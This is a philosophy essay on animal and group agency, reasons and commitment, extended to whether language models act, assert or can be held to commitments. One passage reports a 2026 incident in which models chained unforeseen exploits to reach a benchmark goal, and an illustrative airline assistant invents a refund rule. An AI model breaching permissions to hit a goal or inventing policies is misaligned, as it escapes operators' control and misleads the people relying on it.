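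*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) reports two experiments of this kind with 15 chimpanzees. The animals changed their choice more often when the weak evidence came first (χ² = 14.03 in one experiment and 20.52 in the other). If the order made no difference, chance would produce gaps at least that large less than once in a thousand times.

The chimpanzees did not switch equally often in both orders, so they were not just going with whatever they learned last, nor were they just sticking to their first choice. They may still have followed a fixed ranking of signs. In Schleihauf and colleagues' second experiment, a rattle was the stronger sign and traces of food the weaker. A chimpanzee that always preferred seeing food to hearing it, and hearing it to seeing traces, would have passed both experiments.

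*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* also reports an experiment in which 22 chimpanzees learned that their evidence was bad. After a chimpanzee chose a location where it had seen food through blurry glass, the experimenter revealed either a clear screen or a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it. The chimpanzees switched more often after seeing the picture (χ² = 16.27). When they had chosen by sound, they switched more often after being shown a stone, which could have made the noise, than after being shown a leaf. The picture removes the chimpanzee's reason for its first choice without providing the kind of evidence for another location that a glimpse of food there would. An animal that responds to the picture therefore seems to be assessing its evidence.

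Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, are not convinced by experiments of this kind. They say that a creature responds to a fact as a reason only if it grasps that the fact favours a certain response, and responds because of this. They argue that Schleihauf and colleagues gave the chimpanzees information that overrode their earlier evidence rather than merely casting doubt on it. That worry seems to apply to the stone as well. A chimpanzee that sees what was rattling may just stop expecting food there, without thinking about how good its evidence had been.

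Other studies bear on Davidson's claim that only a creature with the concept of belief can be open to error. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose one of two cups and then offered to exchange the choice for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees were more willing to accept if they hadn't seen where the food went. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* reports that when new evidence contradicted old evidence and was equally strong, apes looked again before choosing, starting where they had originally thought the food was. These results make it harder to say that apes only exchange one reaction for the next, though they don't prove that apes have thoughts about their beliefs.

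In the experiment closest to Brandom's scorekeeping, a chimpanzee made a choice and a competing chimpanzee then made the opposite one. The first could see whether its competitor had evidence, but not what the evidence was. Chimpanzees changed their choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did, although the result was modest (z = 2.02, p = 0.043). This looks a little like keeping track of who is entitled to a claim. But discounting a rival's guess affects only the chimpanzee's own choice, and doesn't require the rival to defend the guess or take it back. The experiments support the view that apes respond to reasons, in at least a modest sense, but they don't show that apes have commitments.

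### Agency without thought

Anyone who thinks that animals act will readily count chimpanzees as agents, but Tyler Burge sets the threshold much lower. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he describes a primitive kind of agency that consists of coordinated behaviour by a whole organism, which serves a function for it and comes from its central capacities for behaviour. A paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating tiny hairs, can be an agent in this sense although it has no beliefs or desires. The widening of a pupil is not action, because it comes from one part of the animal.

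Burge thus addresses what makes guidance the creature's own, which Frankfurt left unclear. But his answer depends heavily on the term "central", and it isn't obvious what is central in an organism with no nervous system. Sweating is also a problem, because it involves most of the body and helps to keep us alive but isn't something we do in the sense that walking is.

For Burge, perception comes later than agency. Anscombe had said little about how a cat's seeing a bird differs from a metal strip's bending in the cold. *Origins of Objectivity*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sets out Burge's answer. Calling a thermostat's state accurate or inaccurate adds nothing to an account of how the temperature affects the strip. A state is perceptual only if explaining it requires mentioning how it represents things and whether they are that way. The cat keeps seeing the bird as the same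 size while the bird's image on its retina grows, and we explain this by saying that the cat perceives how big the bird is.

In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward holds that an agent can move at least parts of its body, has some form of subjective point of view, and has at least rudimentary states such as wanting, trying and perceiving. It must also settle what its body does, meaning that earlier events had not already made its movements inevitable. These conditions exclude the paramecium. Steward holds that a cat stalking a bird meets them, and that human action is a sophisticated form of the same power.

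Steward's last condition is the contentious one. It implies that if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, then no cat has ever stalked a bird and nobody has ever opened an umbrella. This is hard to believe, because we seem able to tell a stalking cat from a falling one without knowing whether physics is deterministic. Her other conditions don't depend on this one, and they already give a reasonable description of what an animal needs in order to act.

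Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a definition that mentions no mental states at all. In "Defining Agency" (2009), they set three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity. A bacterium builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from the water, whereas we decide for ourselves whether the radiator counts as part of the thermostat.
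- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is, at least sometimes, the source of what passes between it and its surroundings. A bacterium that drives itself through the water meets this condition, but one that merely drifts does not.
- **Normativity.** The system regulates its activity by a norm that arises from its own organisation, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard. Swimming towards sugar helps to keep the bacterium going, and swimming towards poison does not.

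On this definition, an agent regulates its exchanges with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. The spider meets all three conditions, but the thermostat doesn't because it does nothing to maintain itself.

People who knowingly harm themselves are a problem for the condition of normativity. A hunger striker acts, but not in a way that sustains her. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama offer a richer account, in which an organism's goals form a network of means and ends that connects with the way it maintains itself, so a single goal needn't aim at survival. The hunger striker still looks like an exception, because she pursues her goal at the expense of the whole organisation that was supposed to set the goal's standard.

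Barandiaran and Rama also base their norms on how a creature maintains itself rather than on the history of its species. Their account has a more acceptable implication than Dretske's for an accidental duplicate of a cat, because a duplicate with a body to feed would have its own standard of success from the start.

The conditions for minimal agency are easy to meet, as its defenders intend. A bacterium that swims towards sugar does something, but the definition doesn't imply that it does so for a reason. A follower of Brandom may object that if "agency" applies this easily, the word no longer has much to do with human action.

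### A layer or a transformation

John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), and Matthew Boyle, in "Additive Theories of Rationality" (2016), state this protest more carefully. They reject the view that a person sees rain and wants to be dry much as a cat does, and simply has a further capacity to reflect on what she sees and wants. McDowell thinks that people share with other animals a sensitivity to their surroundings but have it in a special form, because their perception already involves concepts. On this view, learning a language changes how a person sees and wants things, as well as what she can say about them.

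Boyle has two main objections to the layered picture. If reason is separate from the animal part of us, we have to explain how it can affect our perceptions and desires, much as Descartes had to explain how a mind moves a body. We also have to explain why a person is one subject and not a reasoner attached to an animal.

The woman and the cat both run for shelter, but if Boyle and McDowell are right, her running is open to question in a way that the cat's is not, even if nobody questions it. The two cases may then have less in common than they appear to, so we can't argue against Brandom that commitment plays no part in her running just because a cat runs without it.

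The transformative view doesn't show that the cat fails to act, because language can transform animal agency only if animals already have it. A defender of Brandom could insist that we say cats "act" only by courtesy, but he would still need to explain how stalking a bird differs from sliding off a roof, and his explanation would closely resemble an account of agency. So the transformative view preserves commitment as an account of how agents act, but only for agents who speak.

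Children may undergo such a transformation even though they learn to talk by degrees. Keil doubts that there was a particular day on which a child first acted for a reason, just as there is no particular hair whose loss makes a man bald. Yet some men are bald and others have plenty of hair. A baby who reaches for a cup and a ten-year-old who explains why she moved it may likewise differ in kind, even if every step between them was small.

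### Three judges

Organisations have the capacities that cats lack. A company can make a promise, a government can contradict itself, and a court can give its reasons for a ruling. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents in their own right. Their argument starts from a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in how courts vote.

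Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if a valid contract bound him not to do a certain thing and he did it.

| | Did the contract bind him? | Did he do what it forbade? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

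Each judge is consistent. But if the court adopts the majority's answer to every question, it holds that the contract bound the defendant, that he did what it forbade, and that he isn't liable.

A cleverer way of counting votes won't help, as List and Pettit proved in a general theorem in 2002. Suppose that only the number of votes matters and not who casts them, that the same number is enough for every statement, and that the court has to take a side on each question. The three judges are enough to show the difficulty:

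1. Two judges accept that the contract bound him, two accept that he did what it forbade, and two accept that he is not liable.
2. If two votes are enough for the court to accept a statement, it accepts all three, and they are inconsistent with the law.
3. If two votes are not enough, the court can't accept that the contract bound him. It must therefore accept that the contract did not bind him, which only Judge C believes. So one vote is enough.
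4. Judge A's vote is then enough for the court to accept that he is liable. The court now holds him liable under a contract that, it says, did not bind him.

To be consistent, the court has to give something up. It could let Judge A decide everything, but the court would have no view besides hers. It could require unanimity, but with these judges it would then have no view on anything. Or it could treat some questions differently from others. If the judges vote only on the two premises and let the conclusion follow, the court finds the defendant liable although most of its members think he isn't. If they vote only on the conclusion, the defendant wins, but the court can't explain why without rejecting a premise most of them accept.

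A group could tolerate the contradiction if nobody held it to its word, but a court has to answer to the defendant, who will ask why he has to pay, and to other courts, which will want to know what the ruling implies for their own cases. In Brandom's terms, accepting both premises commits the court to the defendant's liability, while its vote on the conclusion commits it to the opposite, so it is entitled to neither. The problem also builds up over time, as Pettit showed with a political party that votes against raising taxes at one meeting and for more spending on one thing after another at later meetings. Even if a majority supports each decision, the party's budget won't balance. To be answerable for what it has already said, a group needs a procedure that can overrule what most of its members think now.

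### Whether the court acts or only the judges

List and Pettit count a group as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on them in a broadly rational way. If we know every member's view on every question and the procedure for combining them, we also know the group's views, and List and Pettit don't suppose that the group has a separate mind. But we can't work out the court's view on liability from the judges' views on liability alone, because two of them think the defendant should win and the court rules against him.

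This mismatch is not enough to make the court an agent. If three examiners give an essay 58, 60 and 65, the average is 61, a mark that none of them gave, but that doesn't make the average an agent. Having commitments isn't enough either. A dead man's estate can owe money and be sued, but it doesn't do anything itself, and an executor acts for it.

The court differs from the average because it has to fit each ruling to others, and from the estate because it reaches its rulings through its own procedure. Suppose the defendant asks why he has to pay. Judges B and C can explain their votes, but they can't justify the order, because they think it is mistaken. Judge A agrees with the order, but her agreement isn't why he has to pay, since she was outvoted on that question. He has to pay because the contract bound him and he did what it forbade, and only the court holds both of these and draws the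 conclusion on behalf of all three judges. This is hard to describe if only the judges can have commitments.

A critic may grant all this and say that "the court" is only a name for three people who follow a rule. Nobody would count a firm as an agent in addition to its owner if that one person made every decision. The critic's description fits better the more mechanical the procedure is. A rule that derives the conclusion from two votes guides the court much as a thermostat guides a boiler. List and Pettit also describe a procedure in which the members take a provisional vote, check it for conflicts with the group's earlier judgements, and decide together which judgement to change. The members then reason from the group's point of view as well as their own. It seems fair to say that the group corrects itself through them, just as Plato's city goes to war through its constitution.

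Even so, the court has no point of view of the sort Steward requires. It doesn't see or feel anything, and it can act only when particular people act for it. We can say that it acts for reasons if we mean that it forms commitments, keeps them consistent and carries them out. The cat does none of this, but it can move without anyone acting for it. If the judges and clerks all refused to enforce an order they disagreed with, the court would still be committed to the defendant's liability but could not act on that commitment.

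## Whether language models act or take on commitments

Like the court, language models produce reasons when people ask for them, but no judges vote on each reply. Suppose a passenger asks the chat assistant on an airline's website whether she can get a refund after a death in the family. The assistant replies that she can claim one within ninety days of her flight, but the airline has no such rule. The passenger has relied on something that looks like a claim, and perhaps like a promise, but it is not obvious who or what made it.

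The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, that might come next. A further step picks one, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. Engineers adjust the numbers inside the model until it predicts existing text well, then adjust them again so that it produces answers people rate highly. Philosophers who accept this description still disagree about whether the assistant acts, mostly because they apply different criteria.

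### Beliefs, desires and stable goals

By Davidson's standard, the reply is an action only if a belief and a pro-attitude caused it in the right way. The assistant has the language that Davidson thought cats lacked, but it may lack the beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein approach the problem by asking whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

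Their answer to the first question is yes, and one of their main examples is an experiment by Li and colleagues with the board game Othello. The researchers trained a model only on lists of moves, without describing the rules or the board, and it learned to produce legal moves. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict the position on the board from the activity inside the model. The probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves. The researchers left one of these openings out of the training, and the model did equally well after it, which showed that the model had not simply memorised games.

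A probe shows that the information is present, but not that it explains what the model does. The soprano's words also had a meaning, but it had no effect on the glass. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model's outputs depend on these internal states, and that training favours states that track the world because they help to predict the next word. If so, the training resembles the learning of Dretske's cat. The model is also closer to the cat than to the thermostat in that its trainers have to build probes to find out what its states indicate, whereas the thermostat's engineer knew what the metal strip indicated.

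Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. The behaviour of coding agents, which are language models with access to files and programming tools, can seemingly be explained this way. Given a large task, a coding agent breaks it into parts, writes code, runs tests and tries something else when a test fails. Its lack of a body need not matter, since a person who acted only through text could still want things.

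Several facts suggest the opposite. Users set the agent's goals, and it may begin each session with no record of the last. Small changes in the wording of a request can also change its behaviour greatly. The first fact seems the least important, because a man whose employer tells him to pump water still pumps intentionally. Goldstein and Levinstein consider unstable behaviour the most serious threat, because a goal should explain why a system takes many different routes to one result.

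They reply that each session may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation. The second reply needs independent evidence, since almost anything a chat assistant produces could count as an attempt to please. The first is more plausible, but an agent that lasts only as long as a conversation could not keep a promise about the next ninety days.

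### Agents that maintain themselves

The definition of minimal agency that the bacterium satisfied gives a firmer answer. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, accept that someone who equates thinking with drawing inferences from representations can comfortably call a language model an agent. They prefer the three conditions that Barandiaran had earlier proposed with Di Paolo and Rohde, and judge the model as follows:

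- **Individuality.** The model fails, because its own activity does not produce it. Once training is over, its activity doesn't even change it.
- **Normativity.** The model fails, because it does not generate its own goals or standards.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The model partly fails, because it is not the origin and lasting source of its exchanges. A user's prompt starts each one and steers it.

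They compare the model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Engineers give models similar aids, such as stored summaries, written plans and instructions to check their own work. But Leonard was an agent before he lost his memory, and he has a body that needs food. His notes restore an ability to someone who already had aims, so the comparison gives little reason to think that notes could create aims in a model.

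Engineers are most likely to meet the third condition, since a coding agent can continue for many steps after a single instruction. The claim that a model's activity does not affect the model also needs qualifying. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves describe a kind of training in which a model generates several solutions to a problem and receives a higher reward for the better ones. During that training, the model's outputs shape its later behavior, though it still does nothing like building and repairing a membrane.

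Barandiaran and Almendros call the model an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks", whose exchanges have the structure of purposeful activity without any purpose of its own, but they do not conclude that it is trivial. The hunger striker, who acts at the expense of her own survival, raises a doubt about their argument. If a person's aims need not keep her alive, we need a further reason why something that isn't alive can't have aims. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that the striker defies needs she has, whereas the model has none to defy. This is reasonable, but it makes agency depend on having something at stake, and a bacterium has a great deal at stake without having commitments to anyone.

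### Sampling and choosing

Another group of arguments concerns commitment directly. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to attribute its actions to itself. Together these make up the kind of free will that responsibility requires.
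3. Language models have neither.
4. So language models are not morally responsible for anything.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. It is intrinsic if it does not depend on anyone else's interpretation. When a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought means something to her, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the figure is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake.

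The title of Keshet's paper refers to the step that picks the next word. He argues that a random selection from a list of probabilities is not a choice, and few people would disagree. It is less clear that this tells us anything about whether models choose. Suppose that a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7, "No" 0.2 and "Perhaps" 0.1. Its operators can decide how much to leave to chance:

| Method | "Yes" | "No" | "Perhaps" |
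|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the most probable word (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sample from the probabilities as they stand | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Sharpen the probabilities first (temperature 0.5) | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| Sample from the two most probable words only | 78% | 22% | 0% |

Setting the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. Keshet lists greedy decoding among the sampling strategies, although it involves no chance. The airline's assistant does not start or stop choosing when an operator switches it from one decoding strategy to another. Sampling therefore neither creates agency nor rules it out. A woman who tosses a coin to decide between two umbrellas still opens one of them intentionally. Keshet says that free will does not depend on indeterminism, so his point about sampling is a reply only to someone who mistakes unpredictability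 for freedom.

He also says that engineers do not use sampling during training, and that a model learns to predict text without generating any. This is true of the first stage of training. But Barandiaran and Almendros describe training that rewards a model for chains of reasoning it has generated itself, and they credit this training for the success of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. We therefore can't dismiss such a model's reasoning on the ground that it has only learned to continue other people's sentences, though this doesn't show that the model deliberates.

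The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that models lack intrinsic intentionality and never treat an action as their own. For the first part, Keshet relies on John Searle's argument that following rules for manipulating symbols is not understanding, and on Stevan Harnad's question of how symbols could get their meaning only from other symbols. Some models also take in images and sound, but Keshet cites evidence that text still dominates what they produce. That is true of particular systems and could change. For the second part, he observes that a model may produce "one ought to keep promises" in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two.

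A follower of Brandom would object to the second premise. Keshet assumes that a creature must have thoughts about things before it can commit itself, whereas Brandom explains what thoughts are about by the commitments they involve. The court is also a problem for Keshet. It is committed to the defendant's liability, although nothing means anything to the court beyond what it means to the judges. If the judges' understanding is enough to give the court a commitment, then a thing can bear a commitment without having intrinsic intentionality.

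### Commitment as a position

Someone could avoid disputes about the model's internals by denying that the internals matter. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) says that to undertake a commitment is to have a place in a practice of mutual assessment, where others can challenge what one does, impose sanctions and withdraw one's entitlements, and one bears the consequences. He calls this criterion positional and concludes that no behavioural evidence can show that it is met. Similarly, passing a law exam could not show that a woman is a judge, because being a judge depends on an appointment.

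Fenoglio finds three asymmetries between a person and a language model in conversation. Only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people bear commitments and answer for them, and the model's output has no standing until people take it up. He thinks more capable models don't change this. He considers experiments in which Jack Lindsey planted a concept's representation in a model's internal activity and checked whether the model's reports about itself reflected it. The reports sometimes did, but unreliably. He thinks even a reliable report would show only that one state of the system had caused another, not that the system had committed itself to anything.

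He is right that having an ability does not give something a standing, but a standing may still require abilities. If a government appointed a parrot as a judge, its squawks would not become rulings. Behaviour could therefore show whether something has the abilities a standing requires, even if it can't show that the thing has that standing.

It is harder to accept Fenoglio's claim that conventions that emerge among language models are merely stable patterns until people take them up. In Brandom's simplest communities, members create norms by punishing one another, without needing outsiders' approval. Fenoglio would need to explain why machines that challenged and sanctioned one another could not do the same. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a standing, and denies only that a machine could acquire one by its own efforts.

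Fenoglio applies his view to a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To reach a benchmark goal during an evaluation, models chained together a series of exploits that nobody had foreseen. Fenoglio calls this unsupervised execution rather than autonomy, because people had set the goal and the permissions, and people answered for the breach. He is surely right about who had to answer for it, but the models' lack of accountability does not settle whether they acted. If a dog slips its lead and bites a postman, the dog has done something even though its owner pays.

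### Testimony

If assertion is a kind of action, doubts about whether machines can be responsible also give us reason to doubt that they can tell us anything. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, take from Brandom the idea that to assert something is to take responsibility for justifying it. Most philosophers who have considered the matter hold that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. Sparrow and Flenady infer that machines cannot assert anything, so their outputs are not testimony.

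If a clerk had told the passenger about the ninety days, she could have answered any challenge by referring the challenger to the clerk. Because the assistant told her instead, a person has to vouch for the reply. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software is in a similar position. If a colleague disputes the diagnosis, "the machine said so" might excuse the doctor, but justifying the diagnosis would take a reason for relying on the software, such as its record with similar patients.

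Sparrow and Flenady say that machine outputs in themselves give us no reason to believe anything. This is too strong if it means that the outputs are not evidence. Brandom allows that we can infer from a reliable parrot's squawk that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady agree, but add that whoever draws the inference is responsible for it. So if the airline's assistant had been reliable, its reply might have been good evidence of the airline's rules, even though no one had told the passenger anything.

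Sparrow and Flenady's own explanation of why machines can't be responsible concerns remorse and punishment. We look at a person's face and listen to her voice to tell whether she feels remorse or is just annoyed at being caught, and they doubt it would mean anything to say that something like a filing cabinet felt remorse. But companies don't have faces either, and we hold them to what they publish. Sparrow and Flenady say their main argument does not depend on this explanation.

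The argument depends on the claim that only a moral agent can assert, which is open to question. A four-year-old who says that the dog is in the garden has made a claim, and her father can ask how she knows, although nobody holds her fully morally responsible. Sparrow and Flenady point out that people feel shame over careless claims and that professions punish serious errors. This shows that we can judge assertions morally, but not that every speaker has to be a full moral agent. A speaker could perhaps be answerable for its claims without yet being answerable for how it treats people.

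They also deny that ChatGPT has the concept of red. It can produce the sentence "Red things aren't green", but it can't stop at a red light or take responsibility for failing to stop. A driverless car can stop at a red light, so only the inability to take responsibility would apply to machines in general.

### Competence without ownership

Other philosophers who sympathise with Brandom credit language models with much more. If understanding a word consists in knowing what follows from it and what conflicts with it, a vast quantity of human writing is a good source from which to learn this. In "Sapience without Sentience", Ryan Simonelli argues that training on text alone could in principle be enough to master the inferences that give a concept its content. On this view, a model would not need sensations to have the concept of red. Unlike the parrot, a model that has produced "whales are mammals"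 will readily go on to "whales are warm-blooded". Brandom could reply that the model merely has a longer list of responses than the parrot, but it also combines words in ways that did not appear in its training. It is then hard to say what further grasp of the inferences Brandom would be demanding.

Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that whether language models speak depends on which theory of language we apply. Paul Grice's theory requires a speaker to intend the audience to believe something, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. Other theories require causal contact with the things one talks about, or internal states that natural selection has shaped. Each theory can exclude language models by definition, but Grice's requirement also seems to exclude a two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want".

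Leighton proposes starting from the view these theories share, that people use language to coordinate, which requires them to respond suitably to one another, repair misunderstandings and correct mistakes. Models can do all of this. If a user asks what Paris is known for, receives an answer about the Louvre and explains that he meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and describes the Texan town's replica of the Eiffel Tower. For Leighton, this makes the model, in one sense, a participant in linguistic practice.

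Leighton distinguishes sensitivity to norms, the capacity to adjust to them, from responsibility under norms, which requires recognising that one is bound by them. If a user points out that the capital of Australia is Canberra and not Sydney, a language model produces an apology and the right answer, but it may make the same mistake in a new conversation. Leighton concludes that the model has adjusted without taking responsibility for either the mistake or the correction.

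The distinction is useful, but Leighton is less even-handed about responsibility than about speech. The requirement that a responsible speaker be conscious of herself as bound by norms also comes from a particular theory. For Brandom, people can have commitments they haven't noticed, as the woman who waved at the auction did, so someone can fail to acknowledge a commitment and still have it. Failing to acknowledge a commitment matters more for action, because Brandom defines acting intentionally in terms of acknowledging a practical commitment. If Leighton is right about what models lack, that is a stronger reason to deny that they act than to object to other people attributing commitments to them.

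### Brandom on conversation and algorithms

Brandom is more open to the idea of talking machines than Fenoglio, Sparrow and Flenady's use of him might suggest. In *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, a lecture given before language models of this kind existed, Brandom (2007) endorsed a demanding version of Alan Turing's test. He sees no point in denying that something is really talking if we can't tell it from a human speaker in conversations of any length, on any topic. This behavioural criterion is hard to reconcile with Fenoglio's claim that behaviour could never be enough. Perhaps a long enough conversation would include so many challenges, defences and retractions that passing the test would amount to taking part in the practice.

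The lecture's main question is whether the ability to talk breaks down into simpler abilities that a procedure could combine. Long division breaks down in this way, because anyone who can multiply and subtract can divide by following the steps, and people can learn to multiply and subtract before they can divide. For talking, the simpler abilities would have to be ones that something unable to talk could have. Brandom doubts that there is any such set, though he doesn't claim to have a "knock-down argument". His best candidate for an obstacle is the updating of beliefs:

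1. People who make claims must be able to tell what else to revise when they learn something new.
2. What they should revise depends on everything else they accept, so any belief might turn out to bear on any other.
3. Language lets them describe endless peculiar properties. Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When the fridge switches on, the floor is suddenly made of fridgeons.
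4. Speakers have to ignore nearly all such changes, although in some strange situation any one of them could matter.
5. A creature without language can't ignore fridgeons, because it can't consider them in the first place. So we have no reason to expect that the abilities of such creatures could combine into the ability to tell which properties matter.

Language models challenge the fifth step. A model works by arithmetic, which a calculator can do without being able to talk. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that a person would need about 500 million years of full-time work to do by hand the calculations GPT-3 used to summarise a short essay. If a model can identify which new information matters across every subject people discuss, someone has built that ability out of abilities that don't require language. This is possible even if no single multiplication has anything to do with fridgeons,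 just as division can be built from subtractions even though no single subtraction is a division. If models can't reliably identify what matters, Brandom's doubt remains, and by his standard they don't yet talk.

Brandom also describes training as an alternative to building an ability with an algorithm. Children learn to talk through training, in which they respond, see how others react and adjust their next response, and nobody can write out in advance how this works. Language models combine the two, because engineers train them without knowing how to program what they learn, yet the result is an algorithm that a computer can run.

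### Memory, sanctions and recognition

These accounts also differ on what could change their conclusions. The table shows what each implies about three possible changes to current systems. Some entries are inferences, because few of the works discuss all three changes.

| Account | Memory across conversations | Liability to sanction | Recognition by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Helps, if it makes goals and beliefs last | Not relevant in itself | Not relevant in itself |
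| Barandiaran and Almendros | Not enough | Not enough without self-maintenance | Not relevant |
| Keshet | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| Fenoglio | Not enough | Part of having a standing | Part of having a standing |
| Sparrow and Flenady | Not enough | Requires that punishment make sense | Necessary, and it must be mutual |
| Leighton | Not enough unless the system treats its record as binding | Requires a system that can own its claims | Not enough |

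Some assistants can already retrieve what they produced in earlier conversations. Leighton replies that retrieving a statement is not the same as owning it. To own its earlier reasoning, a system would have to identify it as its own, treat it as a constraint on what it does now, and take responsibility for resolving any conflict between the two. Leighton says better training will not close this gap, because the gap is the difference between a tool and an agent. But Leighton also confines the argument to current designs and says they lack an "architecture" for keeping commitments, which sounds like something engineers might build. If they did, Leighton would have to explain how to tell real ownership from a more thorough sensitivity to norms.

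It is hard to say what would count as sanctioning a language model. A company can retrain a model that misbehaves, but that may be no more a sanction than recalibrating a thermometer is. Sparrow and Flenady tie punishment to suffering, and they don't think we could ever tell whether a machine was suffering. But Brandom's sanctions need not involve suffering. One is the loss of entitlement, as when colleagues stop taking a person's word for things. Programmers could likewise start checking a coding agent's changes before accepting them. That alone is only the caution we would show towards a faulty instrument. It would look more like a sanction if the agent could dispute the decision and regain its entitlement by giving good reasons.

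Sparrow and Flenady draw on Brandom's later work, in which he argues that recognition has to go both ways. Whether a woman is a good chess player depends on whether she is recognised as one by the people whose judgement of chess she recognises. Passengers could not give the assistant a standing merely by treating it as a person. It would also have to treat them as entitled to judge its claims. An assistant that apologised to everyone who objected, whatever the objection, would not be doing this, because recognising someone's authority involves being able to tell when she lacks it.

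### Who would owe the refund

We still have to decide what "it" refers to. Suppose the airline calls its assistant Maya. At least four things might have committed themselves to the refund: the language model, the conversation in which the reply appeared, the character Maya, and the airline.

The model is a poor candidate for the bearer of these commitments. Many copies of it run at once, and one may tell a passenger that the refund deadline is ninety days while another tells someone else it is thirty. Other airlines may use the same model with different instructions. If the model bore every commitment its outputs seemed to express, it would be committed to the refund rules of all those airlines together, and nothing would be responsible for making them consistent.

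A single conversation is a better candidate, and it fits Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each session is a separate agent. Within one conversation, the passenger can keep score of what Maya has claimed, point out a contradiction and get a retraction. This may be enough for brief undertakings. If a coding agent produces the sentence "I'll run the tests before I change the file", it can keep to that or fail to within the hour, and the user can ask why if it fails. But when the passenger closes the window, only a record of the conversation remains, which can't pay her or answer questions about what Maya said.

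Maya lasts longer, since she has the same name and manner in every conversation and could remain if the airline switched to a different model. The passenger would naturally say that Maya told her about the refund. However, a character can have commitments in a story that nobody has in reality. When an actor playing a king promises land to a soldier, neither the actor nor anyone else owes the soldier land. The passenger has a complaint because she is not watching a play, but her complaint is against whoever presented Maya to her as a source of information. If the airline recorded and honoured everything Maya promised, "Maya" would work much like a trading name, and the airline would still be keeping the commitments.

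The airline can remember, pay and appear in court. Leighton divides responsibility for a model's outputs among the developers who trained it, the companies that deploy it and the people who rely on it. Here the developer should have disclosed that the model can invent rules, and the passenger might have checked the published terms. The airline chose to use the assistant to answer its customers. It never decided on ninety days, but it may have acquired the commitment without acknowledging it. Sparrow and Flenady warn that it can be unjust to hold people to claims they never vouched for and could not check. That would protect an employee whose manager had told her to use the assistant, but it gives much less protection to the airline, which could have compared the assistant's answers with its own rules before putting the assistant on its website.

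## How reasons and commitments can be tested

Comparing the assistant's replies with the airline's rules would show how often the replies were right, but not whether they depended on the rules or what would happen when a passenger questioned a reply. To find that out, an experimenter has to intervene by changing the reasons for an action, testing whether the stated reason was the one that mattered, challenging a claim, or making a norm harder to follow. Running the same tests on people gives a fair standard of comparison.

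### Changing the reasons

The simplest test is to vary a fact that counts for or against an action, keep everything else as constant as possible, and measure whether the behaviour changes. A shopper who stops buying a jam when she hears of a recall passes. Her choice depends either on the recall or on something that came with the news, such as an alarming red label. Something can therefore pass the test by reacting only to a sign that usually accompanies the reason.

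Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that current language models already show weak responsiveness to reasons, the least demanding of Fischer and Ravizza's three strengths. She observes that models break complex requests into subgoals and balance instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. These aims conflict when someone asks for an opinion of a friend's mediocre novel, and she thinks no exact algorithm could settle such cases unless the model tracked what its users want. She also asks why a system that can respond to other people's reasons couldn't respond to its own.

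Her cautious claim is probably true, but we learn very little from it. The man who would refuse a concert ticket at $5 million but not at $6 million is also weakly responsive. So is the awning that unrolls in the rain, if detecting a fact counts as recognising a reason. Her examples don't show that models do more than this, because none of them varies a reason while holding everything else constant. She also describes reasons-responsiveness as a capacity to think and plan explicitly in terms of reasons, which is much more than the weak condition requires.

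Tracking other people's reasons also does not show that a system has reasons of its own. A con artist can track what his victims want in great detail without treating any of it as a reason to help them, and tracking wants does not show that a system has any itself.

Sekatskaya points out that animals could initiate actions long before any could reason about what to do, whereas a language model can analyse reasons at length but does nothing until prompted. She concludes that responding to reasons doesn't require the ability to initiate action. However, even weak responsiveness requires acting on the reason, so she has to count a prompted reply as an action by the model.

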